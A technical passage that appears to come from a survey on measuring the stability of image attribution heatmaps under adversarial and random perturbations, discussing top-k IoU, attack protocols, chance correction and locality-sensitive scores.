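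The top-k and centre-of-mass attacks lowered the overlap much further, to similar levels. The centre-of-mass attack changed how the maps looked more than the top-k attack did, but the overlap did not reflect this difference. Integrated Gradients was the hardest method to attack. The researchers found CIFAR-10 images more resistant than ImageNet photographs. This fits their argument about image size, although the network and k also differed. These figures come from a small, old network, so they give little indication of the overlap to expect from a current model.

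The random-noise baseline changes how an attacked score should be interpreted. Suppose two methods both have an IoU of 0.10 after an attack, so they look equally unstable, but under random noise at the same budget one scores 0.20 and the other 0.85. The first method's map would probably change under ordinary camera noise, while the second's changes only if somebody searches for the right perturbation.

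The random-noise control should match the attack in how much it actually changes the pixels, as well as in its nominal limit ε. Noise drawn uniformly between −ε and +ε changes a pixel by only ε/2 on average, whereas sign noise changes every pixel by ε. An attack that returns the worst of 300 images also has an advantage over a single random draw, so it makes sense to report both the average and the worst of many draws. The attack and the control should also be run on the same images.

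### Restarts, a margin penalty and a final check

Recent protocols address some of the weaknesses of the original search. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* runs the attack three times on each image, with 100 steps per run. One run starts from a random point close to the original image, and the other two start from random points anywhere within the perturbation budget. If one run gets stuck where no small step helps, the others may still make progress. The step size shrinks to a tenth of its initial value over each run, so early steps make larger changes and later ones refine the result.

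To keep the predicted class, the protocol subtracts a penalty from the objective:

$$\lambda \left[\max_{c \ne y} f_c(x+\delta) - f_y(x+\delta) + m\right]_+.$$

Here $f_y$ is the score of the original class, the maximum is the highest score among the other classes, and the subscript + sets negative values to zero. The margin m is the lead the original class must keep to avoid a penalty. The published setting is m = 0, so the penalty applies only once another class scores higher. If the original class scores 5 and the next class 4, there is no penalty with m = 0, but with m = 2 the penalty would be λ and would push the search back before the class changed. A positive margin therefore helps an evaluator who also wants to limit the loss of confidence.

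After each run, the protocol checks the predicted class again. If the class has changed, the protocol shrinks the perturbation until the original class returns. The reported value is the largest change over the three runs. In ReLU networks, softplus units replace the ReLUs during the search only.

The protocol maximises the angle between the two maps, regardless of which pixels rank highest, and its scores are distances. It needs a different objective for top-k IoU. The pseudocode below combines its restarts and penalty with Ghorbani and colleagues' top-k objective:

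```
function attack(model, x, k, eps, restarts, steps):
    c = predicted class of x
    B = top-k set of the map of x for class c
    smooth = copy of model with softplus instead of ReLU
    lowest = none
    for each restart:
        z = x plus a random perturbation within eps
        for each step:
            M = map of z for class c, from smooth, summing to 1
            goal = -(sum of M over B) - margin penalty
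            z = z + step size * sign(slope of goal at z)
            z = z clipped to within eps of x and to valid values
            if model predicts c for z:
                J = top-k IoU of the maps of x and z, from model
                keep z and J if J is the lowest so far
    return the lowest J and its image
```

On all six networks, the paper's own method, a variant of Integrated Gradients that weights gradients more evenly, was still the most stable of the three methods tested under the stronger attack. Its lead shrank on MobileNetV4, where its largest change was about 51 times smaller than the runner-up's under random perturbations but only about 10 times smaller under attack. However, the paper reports that the lead grew on average across the networks.

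These searches take a lot of computation. A 300-step attack on Integrated Gradients with 100 points along its path evaluates 30,000 points per image, with second derivatives at each. The protocol leaves out one rival method for this reason and another because its maps change in jumps that a gradient search can't follow. LIME's random sampling poses a similar problem.

### Attacking without access to the network

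A black-box attack avoids these derivatives. The one by Pesce and colleagues takes a single step and uses only the model's predictions and explanations. For a photograph of a dog, they look up the second most probable class, perhaps cat, and take the cat image that the model classifies with the most confidence. They compute its heatmap, select the values with the highest positive scores and blend them into the dog photograph at the same positions. With a blending weight of 0.03, a value of 100 in the dog photograph becomes 103 when blended with a value of 200 from the cat image.

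They tested weights from 0.03 to 0.15. On the 0 to 255 scale, the lowest weight can change a value by up to 7.7, close to Ghorbani and colleagues' budget of 8, and the highest can change it by up to 38. Their "top-k" refers to the share of positive values they copy, from 1 to 80 percent, and is unrelated to the k of an overlap score. They measured the total change in the map as a percentage of the original map's scores, which doesn't convert into a top-k IoU.

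On the transformer ViT-B16, with a weight of 0.03 and 1 percent of the values copied, the attack changed the gradient maps by 22 percent, compared with 9 percent for the Gaussian noise baseline. The method is most useful when a gradient search isn't possible, but it tries only one kind of perturbation, so a high overlap after the attack is weak evidence of stability.

### When the predicted class changes

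Random noise and fixed alterations such as blurring have no mechanism for keeping the predicted class, so a label filter, which scores only pairs with an unchanged class, may remove many of them. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar therefore report the retention rate alongside each stability score:

$$\text{retention rate} = \frac{\text{pairs with the same predicted class}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

Suppose 60 of 100 images keep their predicted class after the attack, with a mean IoU of 0.50, and 40 change class, with a mean IoU of 0.10 between the maps of the old and new classes. The mean over all 100 images is 0.34. Filtering out the images that changed class gives a mean of 0.50 at a retention rate of 60 percent. Reporting the filtered mean alongside the retention rate separates the explanation's stability from the model's.

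If the attack changes the predicted class, it seems best to leave the image pair out of the stability score and report its overlap for the original class separately. Computing both maps for the original class makes them comparable, but the second map then explains a class the model no longer predicts, and a user would normally see the map for the new class.

Filtering introduces its own bias, because the images that survive tend to be those the model was sure of. As the noise grows, more of the difficult images drop out, and the mean overlap of the rest may rise. Two models may also retain different images, and then their scores are directly comparable only on the images they share. At very low retention rates, few pairs may be left. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar mark results with less than 0.1 percent retention and advise caution in reading them.

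The filter ignores changes in confidence, as does the condition in Ghorbani and colleagues' formula. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar mention a stricter filter that would limit these changes, but they chose the simpler one because it needs no threshold. They leave open how much the stricter filter would change the scores.

An attack that optimises the image can retain nearly every image by design, because its search can discard candidates whose predicted class changes or shrink the perturbation until the original class returns. The size of the final perturbation is then more useful than the retention rate, since a perturbation shrunk to a tenth of the budget is a much weaker attack than the stated budget implies.

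### What prediction attacks show about heatmaps

Some studies produce the perturbed image with an ordinary prediction attack. Nur and Sadat (2024), in *Impact of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Model Explainability*, used two standard ones on 189 ImageNet photographs and the network EfficientNetV2B0. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel once, by the full budget, in the direction that raises the classification error:

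$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\text{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right),$$

where J is the error for the correct class y and θ stands for the network's weights. The basic iterative method (BIM) takes several smaller steps of this kind, here ten, and clips the result to the budget. The budget was 2.5 percent, or about 6 on the 0 to 255 scale.

Accuracy fell from 89.94 percent to 58.73 percent under FGSM and 45.50 percent under BIM. For 189 images, these percentages correspond to 170, 111 and 86 correct answers, so the figures are consistent. The IoU scores hardly changed:

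| | SmoothGrad | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 19.83% | 34.66% | 24.78% |
| FGSM | 19.63% | 33.67% | 24.57% |
| BIM | 19.46% | 32.75% | 24.63% |

SmoothGrad averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image. The largest drop is 1.91 percentage points, for Grad-CAM under BIM. A reader could easily conclude that the explanations remained stable under an attack that halved the accuracy.

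But Nur and Sadat compared the top 15 percent of pixels in each map with an outline of the object, rather than comparing the clean map with the attacked map, so their IoU is a localisation score. As in the earlier example of the dog's head and tail, two maps can get the same localisation score without sharing a top pixel. This is possible at Grad-CAM's IoU of about one third if, for example, the object covers 30 percent of the image. The two maps could also be identical, and readers can't tell from the table which is the case.

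FGSM and BIM are also designed to raise the classification error, not to change the map. If the directions that change the prediction and the explanation are close to orthogonal, a prediction attack may disturb the explanation little more than noise does. BIM also changed the predicted class from correct to incorrect for at least 84 of the 189 images, and because the study didn't filter by label, it compares maps for different predictions. If the network mistakes one kind of shark for another, the hot region may well stay on the shark. Nur and Sadat reasonably conclude that their metrics may be too insensitive to reveal an attack. The results don't show that the maps would resist an explanation attack.

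### Signs of a failed attack

The clearest warning that the search has failed is that the attack lowers the overlap no more than random noise does at the same budget. This happened in Pesce and colleagues' experiments with ResNet-18 and DeepLIFT SHAP. Copying 1 percent of the values at a weight of 0.03 changed the maps by 11.5 percent, while the noise baseline changed them by 15.1 percent. Noise also changed the maps more than the attack did at all the other weights when they copied 1 or 5 percent of the values. These results contradict the paper's claim that the attack clearly outperforms the baseline at equal weights, and an evaluator who used these settings would overestimate the stability of the maps.

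The budget provides another test. Every perturbation allowed at a budget of 4 is also allowed at 8, so for a fixed set of images the lowest possible overlap can't rise with the budget. Several other symptoms point to particular faults:

| Symptom | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The overlap is exactly 1 for gradient maps of a ReLU network | The second derivatives were zero and the image never moved |
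| The objective improves on the softplus network but the overlap on the original doesn't fall | β is too small for the two networks' maps to match |
| The overlap rises with the budget | The search got stuck, or the label filter removed the images that changed most |
| More steps or restarts still lower the overlap clearly | The search was too short |
| The final perturbation is much smaller than the budget | The class changed early, or the final check shrank the perturbation |

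If the overlap is high under both noise and attack, either the map is stable or the attack may not work. To test the attack, the evaluator can run the same code on simple gradient maps of an ordinary ReLU network, where explanation attacks have worked before. If the overlap under attack there isn't well below the overlap under noise, the attack is probably faulty.

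## Choosing k and comparing the score with chance

The score depends on k, the number of top positions the evaluator compares. Ghorbani and colleagues used 1,000 pixels, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar used 100 colour values, and Nur and Sadat used the top 15 percent of each map. Changing k can reverse the ranking of two methods, and it also changes how much two unrelated maps would overlap by chance.

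### How k can reverse a comparison

The overlap changes only when positions cross the boundary between ranks k and k + 1. Suppose the attack changes no score by more than η. A position can then drop out of the top k only if its clean score is at most 2η above the score at rank k + 1, because one can fall by η while the other rises by η. The possible loss therefore depends on how many positions lie in that band. Many heatmaps have a few high scores and thousands of low ones close together, so a large k tends to put the boundary among closely spaced scores. But each lost position lowers the overlap less when k is large, so the overlap can rise or fall as k grows.

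In the following example, two attribution methods each assign eight positions a percentage of the total score. The attack changes four of these scores by 2 percentage points each in both methods.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A, clean | 30 | 24 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Method A, attacked | 30 | 24 | 9 | 8 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Method B, clean | 21 | 20 | 19 | 18 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
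| Method B, attacked | 19 | 18 | 21 | 20 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

Method A has a wide gap after its second position (24 to 11), and method B has one after its fourth (18 to 7). The top-k IoU for each k is:

| k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| Method B | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At k = 2, A looks perfectly stable and B completely unstable. At k = 4, B looks perfectly stable and A has an IoU of 0.33. An evaluator who sees these results before choosing k can pick a value that favors either method, so it's best to fix k in advance.

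### The overlap expected by chance

Suppose two maps have nothing to do with each other, and every one of the n positions is equally likely to rank in the top k. Each of the k positions in the first top-k set then has a probability of k/n of being in the second set too. The expected number of shared positions is k²/n, which gives

$$E[p] = \frac{k}{n}, \qquad E[J] \approx \frac{k/n}{2 - k/n}$$

for the top-k intersection p and the top-k IoU J. The second formula applies the conversion p/(2 − p) to a mean, so it is only approximate. With eight positions and k = 2, it gives 0.14, while the exact value is 0.18. With tens of thousands of pixels the difference is negligible. For a map of 224 by 224 pixels, the chance levels are:

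| k | Share of the map | Expected intersection | Expected IoU | Lowest possible IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2% | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0 |
| 5,018 | 10% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 10,035 | 20% | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 25,088 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 37,632 | 75% | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The last column follows from counting positions. Two sets of k positions can't cover more than n positions together, so they must share at least 2k − n. When k exceeds n/2, the sets must overlap, and the IoU can't fall below 2k/n − 1. When k is 75 percent of n, the IoU is at least 0.5 however strong the attack is.

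In a short text, the top k features can easily make up 75 percent of the input, a share few evaluators would use for an image. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, explained a language model's decisions on inputs of 5 to 113 tokens (words or parts of words). At k = 4, two random rankings share on average 4 percent of their top four tokens for the longest input and 80 percent for the shortest. Any two rankings of five tokens share at least three of their top four, so their IoU is at least 0.6.

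### Correcting the score

An intersection of 0.30 is far above chance at k = 1,000 on such a map, but it is exactly the chance level when k is 30 percent of the positions. A correction puts both on one scale:

$$p_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{p - k/n}{1 - k/n}.$$

The result is 1 for identical sets and averages 0 for unrelated ones. It is negative if the sets share fewer positions than expected.

The formula comes from research on feature selection, in which an algorithm picks the inputs that a model should use. Researchers rerun the algorithm on different samples of the data to see whether it picks the same inputs. Kuncheva (2007), in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, wanted a measure that rises with the number of shared features, has fixed limits and stays constant for features picked at random. She divided the excess over chance by the largest possible excess. With r shared features,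 this gives

$$\frac{r - k^2/n}{k - k^2/n} = \frac{rn - k^2}{k(n - k)}.$$

Dividing the numerator and denominator of the first fraction by k gives the correction above. In Kuncheva's example, two runs rank ten features and share two of their top three. The intersection is 0.67 as a fraction of k, the IoU is 0.50, and the corrected index is 11/21, or about 0.52. She also compared ten random rankings of the features with each other. Their average IoU rose with k, while her index stayed near zero.

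*An information theoretic approach to quantify the stability of feature selection* (2024) says that Kuncheva's index and the IoU, which it calls the Jaccard index, appear to be the two most widely accepted measures for such sets. In *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018) list correction for chance among five properties that a stability measure should have, and find that none of 15 published measures has all five. *TangledFeatures* (2025) applies the index to the top-k features according to SHAP, an attribution method, but it measures stability when the data are resampled, without an attack.

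For a single k and a single map size, the correction cannot change the order of two methods, because it is a straight-line function of p. For the same reason, correcting the mean gives the same result as averaging the corrected scores. The correction does matter when k or the number of positions differs. Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, added random noise to four kinds of images and measured the top-k intersection of the Integrated Gradients maps. The last column of this table applies the correction to their results, with n as the number of pixels:

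| Images | Pixels | k | Chance level | Intersection | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 784 | 100 | 0.128 | 0.750 | 0.713 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 784 | 100 | 0.128 | 0.539 | 0.471 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 1,024 | 100 | 0.098 | 0.822 | 0.802 |
| Flower | 16,384 | 1,000 | 0.061 | 0.820 | 0.809 |

The traffic signs and the flowers had the same noise budget, and the correction reverses their order. The difference between them is tiny in both columns, so the two are about equally stable under noise.

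An evaluator who has only IoU values should convert each image's IoU to an intersection before correcting for chance. Correcting the IoU directly, by subtracting the expected IoU, also gives a scale from 0 to 1, but the values differ. At k = 50 percent, an intersection of 0.60 becomes 0.20 after correction, while the corresponding IoU of 0.43 becomes 0.14.

### Unrelated images as a control

The chance level k/n assumes that the top pixels are equally likely to be anywhere. This is rarely true of photographs, because people tend to put the subject in the middle. If the top pixals always fall in the central quarter of the image, there are only n/4 possible positions, and the expected intersection rises to 4k/n. When k is 20 percent of n, two unrelated photographs would have an expected intersection of 0.80 instead of 0.20. The standard correction for chance would turn this into 0.75, which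 looks like strong stability.

The same holds for any preferred location. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that position i is in the top-k set of a randomly chosen image. The expected number of positions shared by the maps of two independently chosen images is

$$\sum_i \pi_i^2 = \frac{k^2}{n} + \sum_i \left(\pi_i - \frac{k}{n}\right)^2.$$

The last sum is zero if all positions are equally likely and positive otherwise, so any preference for certain positions raises the chance level above its uniform value.

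Smoothness can raise the mean IoU expected by chance without changing the mean intersection. Suppose the top-k set is always one square patch, equally likely to be in any of 49 non-overlapping places. Two unrelated maps then overlap completely in one case out of 49 and otherwise not at all. The mean intersection is 1/49, or 0.020, the same as for scattered pixels covering the same share of the image. But the mean IoU is also 0.020, about twice the value from the formula, because the overlap is always complete or zero. A perfect score on a single image is also much weaker evidence of stability, since it happens by chance once in 49 pairs, whereas with 1,000 scattered pixels it would practically never happen.

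An evaluator can account for both effects by measuring the chance level instead of calculating it. A natural control is to compare the attacked map of each image with the clean maps of the other images, using the same model, attribution method and k. The mean overlap of these unrelated pairs then replaces k/n in the correction. This needs no new heatmaps, and 100 images provide 9,900 pairs. Kamath and colleagues note that their variants of the overlap score can also compare maps of different images, as long as the maps have the same dimensions.

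This version of the correction can change the order of methods even when they share the same k. Suppose method A has an intersection of 0.45 after the attack and 0.05 between unrelated images, while method B has 0.60 and 0.50. B has the higher raw score, but the corrected scores are 0.42 for A and 0.20 for B, because most of B's overlap comes from highlighting similar places in every image.

The control depends on which images are paired. The heatmaps of two dog portraits will probably overlap more than those of a dog and a bridge, so pairs from the same class set a stricter standard. Reporting results for both same-class and mixed-class pairs would show how much of the overlap is common to all images and how much is typical of the class.

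The control with unrelated images can't detect a method's preference for something whose position varies from image to image. A handwritten digit in MNIST covers about 150 of the 784 pixels, and Integrated Gradients with a black reference gives every black pixel a score of zero. If a method picked 100 of the 150 inked pixels at random, two picks on the same image would have an expected intersection of 0.67 as a fraction of k. The uniform chance level is only 0.13, and the control would also be well below 0.67 because different digits cover different pixels. Random top-k sets drawn from the inked pixels are a better baseline. The MNIST result of 0.75 under noise is much less impressive compared with 0.67, although the comparison is rough because the noise also gives black pixels nonzero scores.

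### The Grad-CAM grid

A Grad-CAM map is smooth and has very few independent positions. Each cell of its 7 by 7 grid fills 1,024 pixels of the enlarged map, so a top-k set with k = 1,000 covers roughly one cell, and the score depends mostly on whether the highest cell stays the highest. The IoU is close to 1 if it does, 0 if a distant cell overtakes it, and somewhere in between if a neighbouring cell does, because interpolation spreads each peak into the cells around it.

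Suppose Grad-CAM and a simple gradient map both have a mean IoU of 0.8 at k = 1,000. For the gradient map, this could mean that every image kept about 89 percent of its top pixels. For Grad-CAM, it could mean that the top pixels stayed the same on four images out of five and all of them changed on the fifth. A doctor who depends on the maps would probably consider the second case worse.

The preference for the centre also has a strong effect on such a small grid. If the highest cell is always one of the nine in the middle, each equally likely, the highest cells of two unrelated photographs coincide one time in nine, compared with one in 49 if all the cells were equally likely.

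A larger k helps, since 20 percent of the pixels correspond to about ten cells. For Grad-CAM alone, ranking the original 49 cells and comparing the top 5 or 10 is simpler, with chance intersections of 0.10 and 0.20. To compare Grad-CAM with a gradient method, the evaluator can average the gradient map over the same blocks of 32 by 32 pixels, which gives both methods 49 positions. If Grad-CAM's lead disappears after this step, it was probably due to the coarse grid.

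### Ways of setting k

A fixed count is the simplest choice and works well when all maps have the same size. When sizes differ, the same count selects a different fraction of each map. For example, the top 1,000 pixels make up 2 percent of a 224 by 224 map but 6 percent of a 128 by 128 map.

Setting k as a percentage keeps the uniform chance level constant across image sizes, but it ignores the size of the object. If an object covers 5 percent of the image, at least three quarters of the top 20 percent is background. Scores there may be so close that tiny changes reorder them.

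Plotting overlap against k shows where the curves for two methods cross. These curves can be irregular, as in Kuncheva's results on spam filtering. With 57 possible features and a precise enough evaluation of each candidate, all ten runs picked the frequency of the dollar sign first, so the index was 1 at k = 1. It then dropped because the runs disagreed about the next features, and was fairly high again near the end of the curve, where they agreed on which features were useless. Chance can't explain the late rise, because the index corrects for it. *Analysis of ensemble feature selection for correlated high-dimensional RNA-Seq cancer data* (2020) found that stability usually increased with the number of selected variables. For one method on a kidney cancer dataset, however, it was above 0.5 for the smallest set and then fell rapidly.

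Averaging over k reduces the curve to one number, but the range of k can determine which method scores higher. In the example with eight positions, the mean IoU over k = 1 to 7 is 0.79 for method A and 0.64 for method B. Over k = 3 to 7, it is 0.70 for A and 0.90 for B. An average over every k up to n also has a high chance level, about 0.5 for the intersection and 0.39 for the IoU, so each value should be corrected for chance before averaging. Kamath and colleagues define a distance between two maps that sums the differences at all values of k, with weights that decrease as k grows. These weights suit a user who looks mainly at the highest-ranked positions, and in the example they would favour A.

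Finally, k can depend on the map. Kamp and colleagues set k to the number of peaks, which are tokens that score higher than both neighbours and above the average for the text. The average k was 4.5 for a variant of SHAP and 7.3 for Integrated Gradients, while human annotators had highlighted about 4 tokens. Integrated Gradients and a related method agreed better with the other methods under this rule than with k fixed at 4. The advantage shrank as the fixed k grew and disappeared above k = 5. The experiment compared different methods on unaltered text, so it doesn't show whether the rule is useful under attack.

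If k is set from the number of peaks in each map, the clean and attacked maps may have different values of k. The overlap then reflects changes in both size and position, as threshold IoU does. Nogueira and colleagues point out that Kuncheva's index is defined only for sets of a constant size. The number of shared positions expected by chance is still easy to calculate, at $k_1 k_2/n$ for sets of sizes $k_1$ and $k_2$. But if one set lies inside the other, it's unclear what should count as perfect overlap. Taking k from the clean map and using it for both maps avoids the problem.

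Images would also need some smoothing first. In a map of pure noise, about one pixel in nine is higher than all eight of its neighbours, so a 224 by 224 map would have about 5,500 peaks, nearly all of them above the average.

For most purposes, reporting the score at two or three percentages chosen in advance, each with its measured chance level, seems a good compromise. It takes little space and reveals at least the larger reversals.

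### Four values of k in a brain-decoding study

In *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* (July 2026), Bok, Waseda and colleagues report the IoU at four values of k. They trained decoders that take a brain scan of a person looking at a photograph and predict how the image model CLIP represents that photograph. They also trained decoders for FARE and TeCoA, two versions of CLIP with extra training against adversarial perturbations. To make the heatmaps, they covered patches of the photograph and measured how much this worsened the match between the decoder's prediction and the model's representation. The patches were 3 to 65 pixels wide, and summing the results across sizes should make the maps fairly smooth.

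The IoU compares the heatmap for standard CLIP with the heatmap for each of the other versions. Both maps explain the same unaltered photograph, so the scores measure agreement between models and say nothing about stability under attack. These are the means for the first of four subjects, with the uniform chance level added:

| Compared with standard CLIP | Top 1% | Top 5% | Top 10% | Top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
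| FARE-2 | 0.082 | 0.166 | 0.219 | 0.296 |
| FARE-4 | 0.062 | 0.133 | 0.185 | 0.260 |
| TeCoA-2 | 0.040 | 0.105 | 0.158 | 0.239 |
| TeCoA-4 | 0.037 | 0.102 | 0.154 | 0.233 |
| Uniform chance | 0.005 | 0.026 | 0.053 | 0.111 |

The numbers 2 and 4 are the training perturbation budgets on the 0 to 255 scale. The four versions have the same order in every column, so this comparison doesn't depend on k, which readers couldn't have known from a single column.

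All the scores rise with k, partly because larger sets overlap more by chance. When k goes from 10 to 20 percent, the IoU for FARE-2 increases by 0.077 and the chance level by 0.058. The scores also vary widely between photographs. At 1 percent, the standard deviation for FARE-2 is 0.127, larger than the mean of 0.082, which suggests that many photographs have almost no overlap and a few have a lot.

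Bok and colleagues conclude that the adversarially trained versions rely on different parts of the image than standard CLIP does. A control with unrelated photographs would probably strengthen this conclusion, because if chance overlap were above the uniform level, the observed overlap would look even smaller by comparison. It would also help to compare the maps of two separately trained decoders for standard CLIP. If their IoU were also around 0.1 at 1 percent, the low scores would reflect noisy maps more than a difference between the models.

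### The k of the attack and the k of the score

The top-k attack has its own k, the number of clean top pixels whose importance it tries to reduce. Kamath and colleagues call this number t, and it can differ from the k used in the score. On MNIST they attacked the top 200 pixels and scored the top 100, but on the other three datasets in the table above they used the same number for both.

When the attack targets a different k from the one used for scoring, it may make changes that don't affect the score. An attack on the top 200 pixels can succeed by pushing out those ranked 101 to 200, which leaves the overlap of the top 100 unchanged. An attack on the top 1,000 may move pixels to rank 3,000, where they are still in the top 5,000. In both cases, the score can overstate stability at the reported k.

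This also affects curves over k. If one attack with a fixed t produces all the images, the curve shows how the damage from that attack is distributed over the ranks, but not the lowest overlap an attacker could reach at each k. To measure that, the evaluator would have to run a separate attack for each k, so three values would take three times as much computation. Computing the overlap at every k for all the candidate images from one search, and keeping the lowest value for each k, takes less computation. However, because that search was optimized for t, separate attacks may find lower overlaps at other values of k.

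Kamath and colleagues varied the k used in the score under attack. They plotted the average intersection for k up to 100 pixels on the three datasets of small images and up to 1,000 on the flowers, for both the top-k attack and random noise. They did this for normally trained networks and two kinds of networks trained for robustness. A non-exhaustive search found no similar studies from 2025 or 2026, so there is little recent evidence on whether comparisons between attribution methods under attack would hold at a different k.

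## Distance, order and magnitude, which the score ignores

The top-k IoU depends only on which positions the two sets share. A pixel that moves by one position counts as lost, just like a pixel that moves across the whole image. The measure also ignores the order of the positions within each set and the size of their scores. Several other measures detect these changes, but most need their own chance level, and some mislead in new ways.

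### Near misses

Suppose the k highest-scoring pixels form a vertical line one pixel wide. If an attack shifts the line sideways by one pixel, the sets before and after the attack share no pixels, and the IoU is 0. If the pixels instead form a 32-by-32 block, the same shift leaves 31 of the 32 columns overlapping, and the IoU is 0.94.

| Sideways shift | IoU, line | IoU, block | Matched within 2 pixels, line | Matched within 2 pixels, block | Distance between centres |
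|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 0 | 0.94 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 pixels | 0 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.75 | 10 |
| 100 pixels | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

For the line, the IoU is the same whether the shift is one pixel or 100. This affects comparisons between attribution methods. The top pixels of gradient maps are often scattered or lie along thin edges, while those of Grad-CAM maps form patches, so Grad-CAM can score higher even if both maps move by the same distance.

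Kamath and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the AAAI conference in 2024, argue that the top-k intersection overpenalises such small shifts. They show three attacked flower photographs with intersections between 0.04 and 0.45, although the high scores stay on the flower. Their locality-sensitive scores, called LENS, count a pixel as matched if the other set has a pixel within w positions of it, horizontally, vertically and diagonally. With T and T′ as the clean and attacked top-k sets, and $N_w(T)$ as all positions within w of T, the two scores are

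$$\text{LENS-precision} = \frac{|T \cap N_w(T')|}{k}, \qquad \text{LENS-recall} = \frac{|T' \cap N_w(T)|}{k}.$$

Precision is the share of top pixels in the clean map that have a top pixel from the attacked map nearby, and recall is the share of top pixels in the attacked map that have one from the clean map nearby. Common usage would swap these names when the clean map is the reference. At w = 0 both equal the top-k intersection, and neither can fall as w grows.

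In one of their examples, an attack on a flower photograph leaves an intersection of 0.14 at k = 1,000, or an IoU of about 0.08. At w = 2, recall is 0.40 and precision is 0.62. Much of the apparent loss therefore comes from small shifts in position, but 60 percent of the attacked map's top pixels still lie more than two pixels from any top pixel in the clean map.

### A chance level for LENS

A tolerance of w pixels makes accidental matches much more likely. If the k pixels of one set are scattered at random over n positions, the chance that at least one of them lies within w of a given position is roughly

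$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{(2w+1)^2}{n}\right)^k.$$

For k = 1,000 on a 224 by 224 map and w = 3, the 7 by 7 pixel windows around scattered top pixels cover 62 percent of the map. Two unrelated maps with scattered top pixels would therefore have a LENS score of about 0.62, compared with an ordinary intersection of 0.02, so a score of 0.70 would be barely better than chance.

The chance level is much lower if the top pixels cluster. A compact block of about 32 by 32 pixels grows to 38 by 38 when w = 3, which covers only 3 percent of the image. If the clean top pixels form such a block and the attacked ones are scattered across the image, precision is about 0.62 and recall about 0.03. Precision alone wouldn't reveal that the attack had scattered the top pixels, so it's safer to report both numbers. Real maps lie somewhere between a block and a random scatter, so the chance level is best estimated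 by computing LENS between the maps of unrelated images, as for the ordinary intersection.

The table shows the results Kamath and colleagues report for Integrated Gradients on normally trained networks. The attack is Ghorbani and colleagues' top-k attack, and the noise is their random baseline. The last column gives precision for diverse pixels, a variant of the score discussed below.

| Images | w | Perturbation | Intersection | Precision | Recall | Diverse precision |
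|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | Attack | 0.46 | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| MNIST | 1 | Noise | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Fashion MNIST | 1 | Attack | 0.38 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Fashion MNIST | 1 | Noise | 0.54 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Flower | 2 | Attack | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.96 |
| Flower | 2 | Noise | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| ImageNet | 3 | Attack | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.75 |
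| ImageNet | 3 | Noise | 0.31 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

Kamath and colleagues emphasise that precision is above 90 percent on MNIST and Fashion MNIST, while the intersection is near 40 percent. Recall is just as high on Fashion MNIST, so most of the change there seems to be local. On MNIST, however, recall is only 62 percent. These images are so small that 100 scattered pixels would give 68 percent on either measure.

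LENS scores on MNIST are also too close to the maximum to distinguish well between maps. Kamath and colleagues show one digit with two kinds of random noise. Noise drawn separately for the image gives an intersection of 0.68 and a LENS score of 0.99, while a single noise pattern used for all images gives 0.62 and 1.0. They describe the second map as visibly less similar to the original, which agrees with the order of the intersection scores but not the LENS scores.

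LENS is more useful on ImageNet. Under noise, the intersection is 0.31 but LENS is 0.85, so most of the displaced pixels moved by only a few positions. Under attack, around 70 percent of the top pixels still have no match within three pixels. The intersection is low in both cases, but LENS shows that noise and the attack change the map differently. The paper concludes that the fragility of attributions is an effect of the metric. This fits the results for noise but contradicts the ImageNet results under attack, where the maps remain fragile even with the more tolerant score.

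The worst-case LENS scores are unknown and may be lower than these, because the attack tried to lower the importance of the clean top pixels, not the LENS score. Kamath and colleagues tried attacking LENS directly and found that this attack was weaker, even when they measured its success by LENS. They conclude that an effective attack on locality-sensitive scores may need a different approach.

### Spreading the top pixels out

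Kamath and colleagues also suggest changing which pixels are compared. To build their diverse top-k set, they take the highest-scoring pixel, exclude all pixels within w of it, take the highest-scoring pixel that remains, and repeat until they have k pixels. They reason that an image may have several important parts, and that an explanation is easier to attack when a single high-scoring patch fills the whole top-k set.

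For the flower photograph with an intersection of 0.14, the diverse sets have an intersection of 0.22. Adding the tolerance of w = 2 raises it to 0.95 for recall and 0.93 for precision. Scores can be this high even when the map is unstable, because the selection rule forces the pixels to cover much of the image whatever the map shows. With w = 2, any two chosen pixels are at least three positions apart in one direction, so each takes up at least 3 by 3 positions. A thousand of them need about 9,000 of the 16,384 positions in a 128 by 128 image, or 55 percent. Their 5 by 5 windows usually cover more, so almost any other pixel will have a match nearby.

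A hot patch of 32 by 32 pixels fits only 121 pixels at this spacing. The other 879 must come from lower-scoring parts of the image, which a user would hardly call the explanation.

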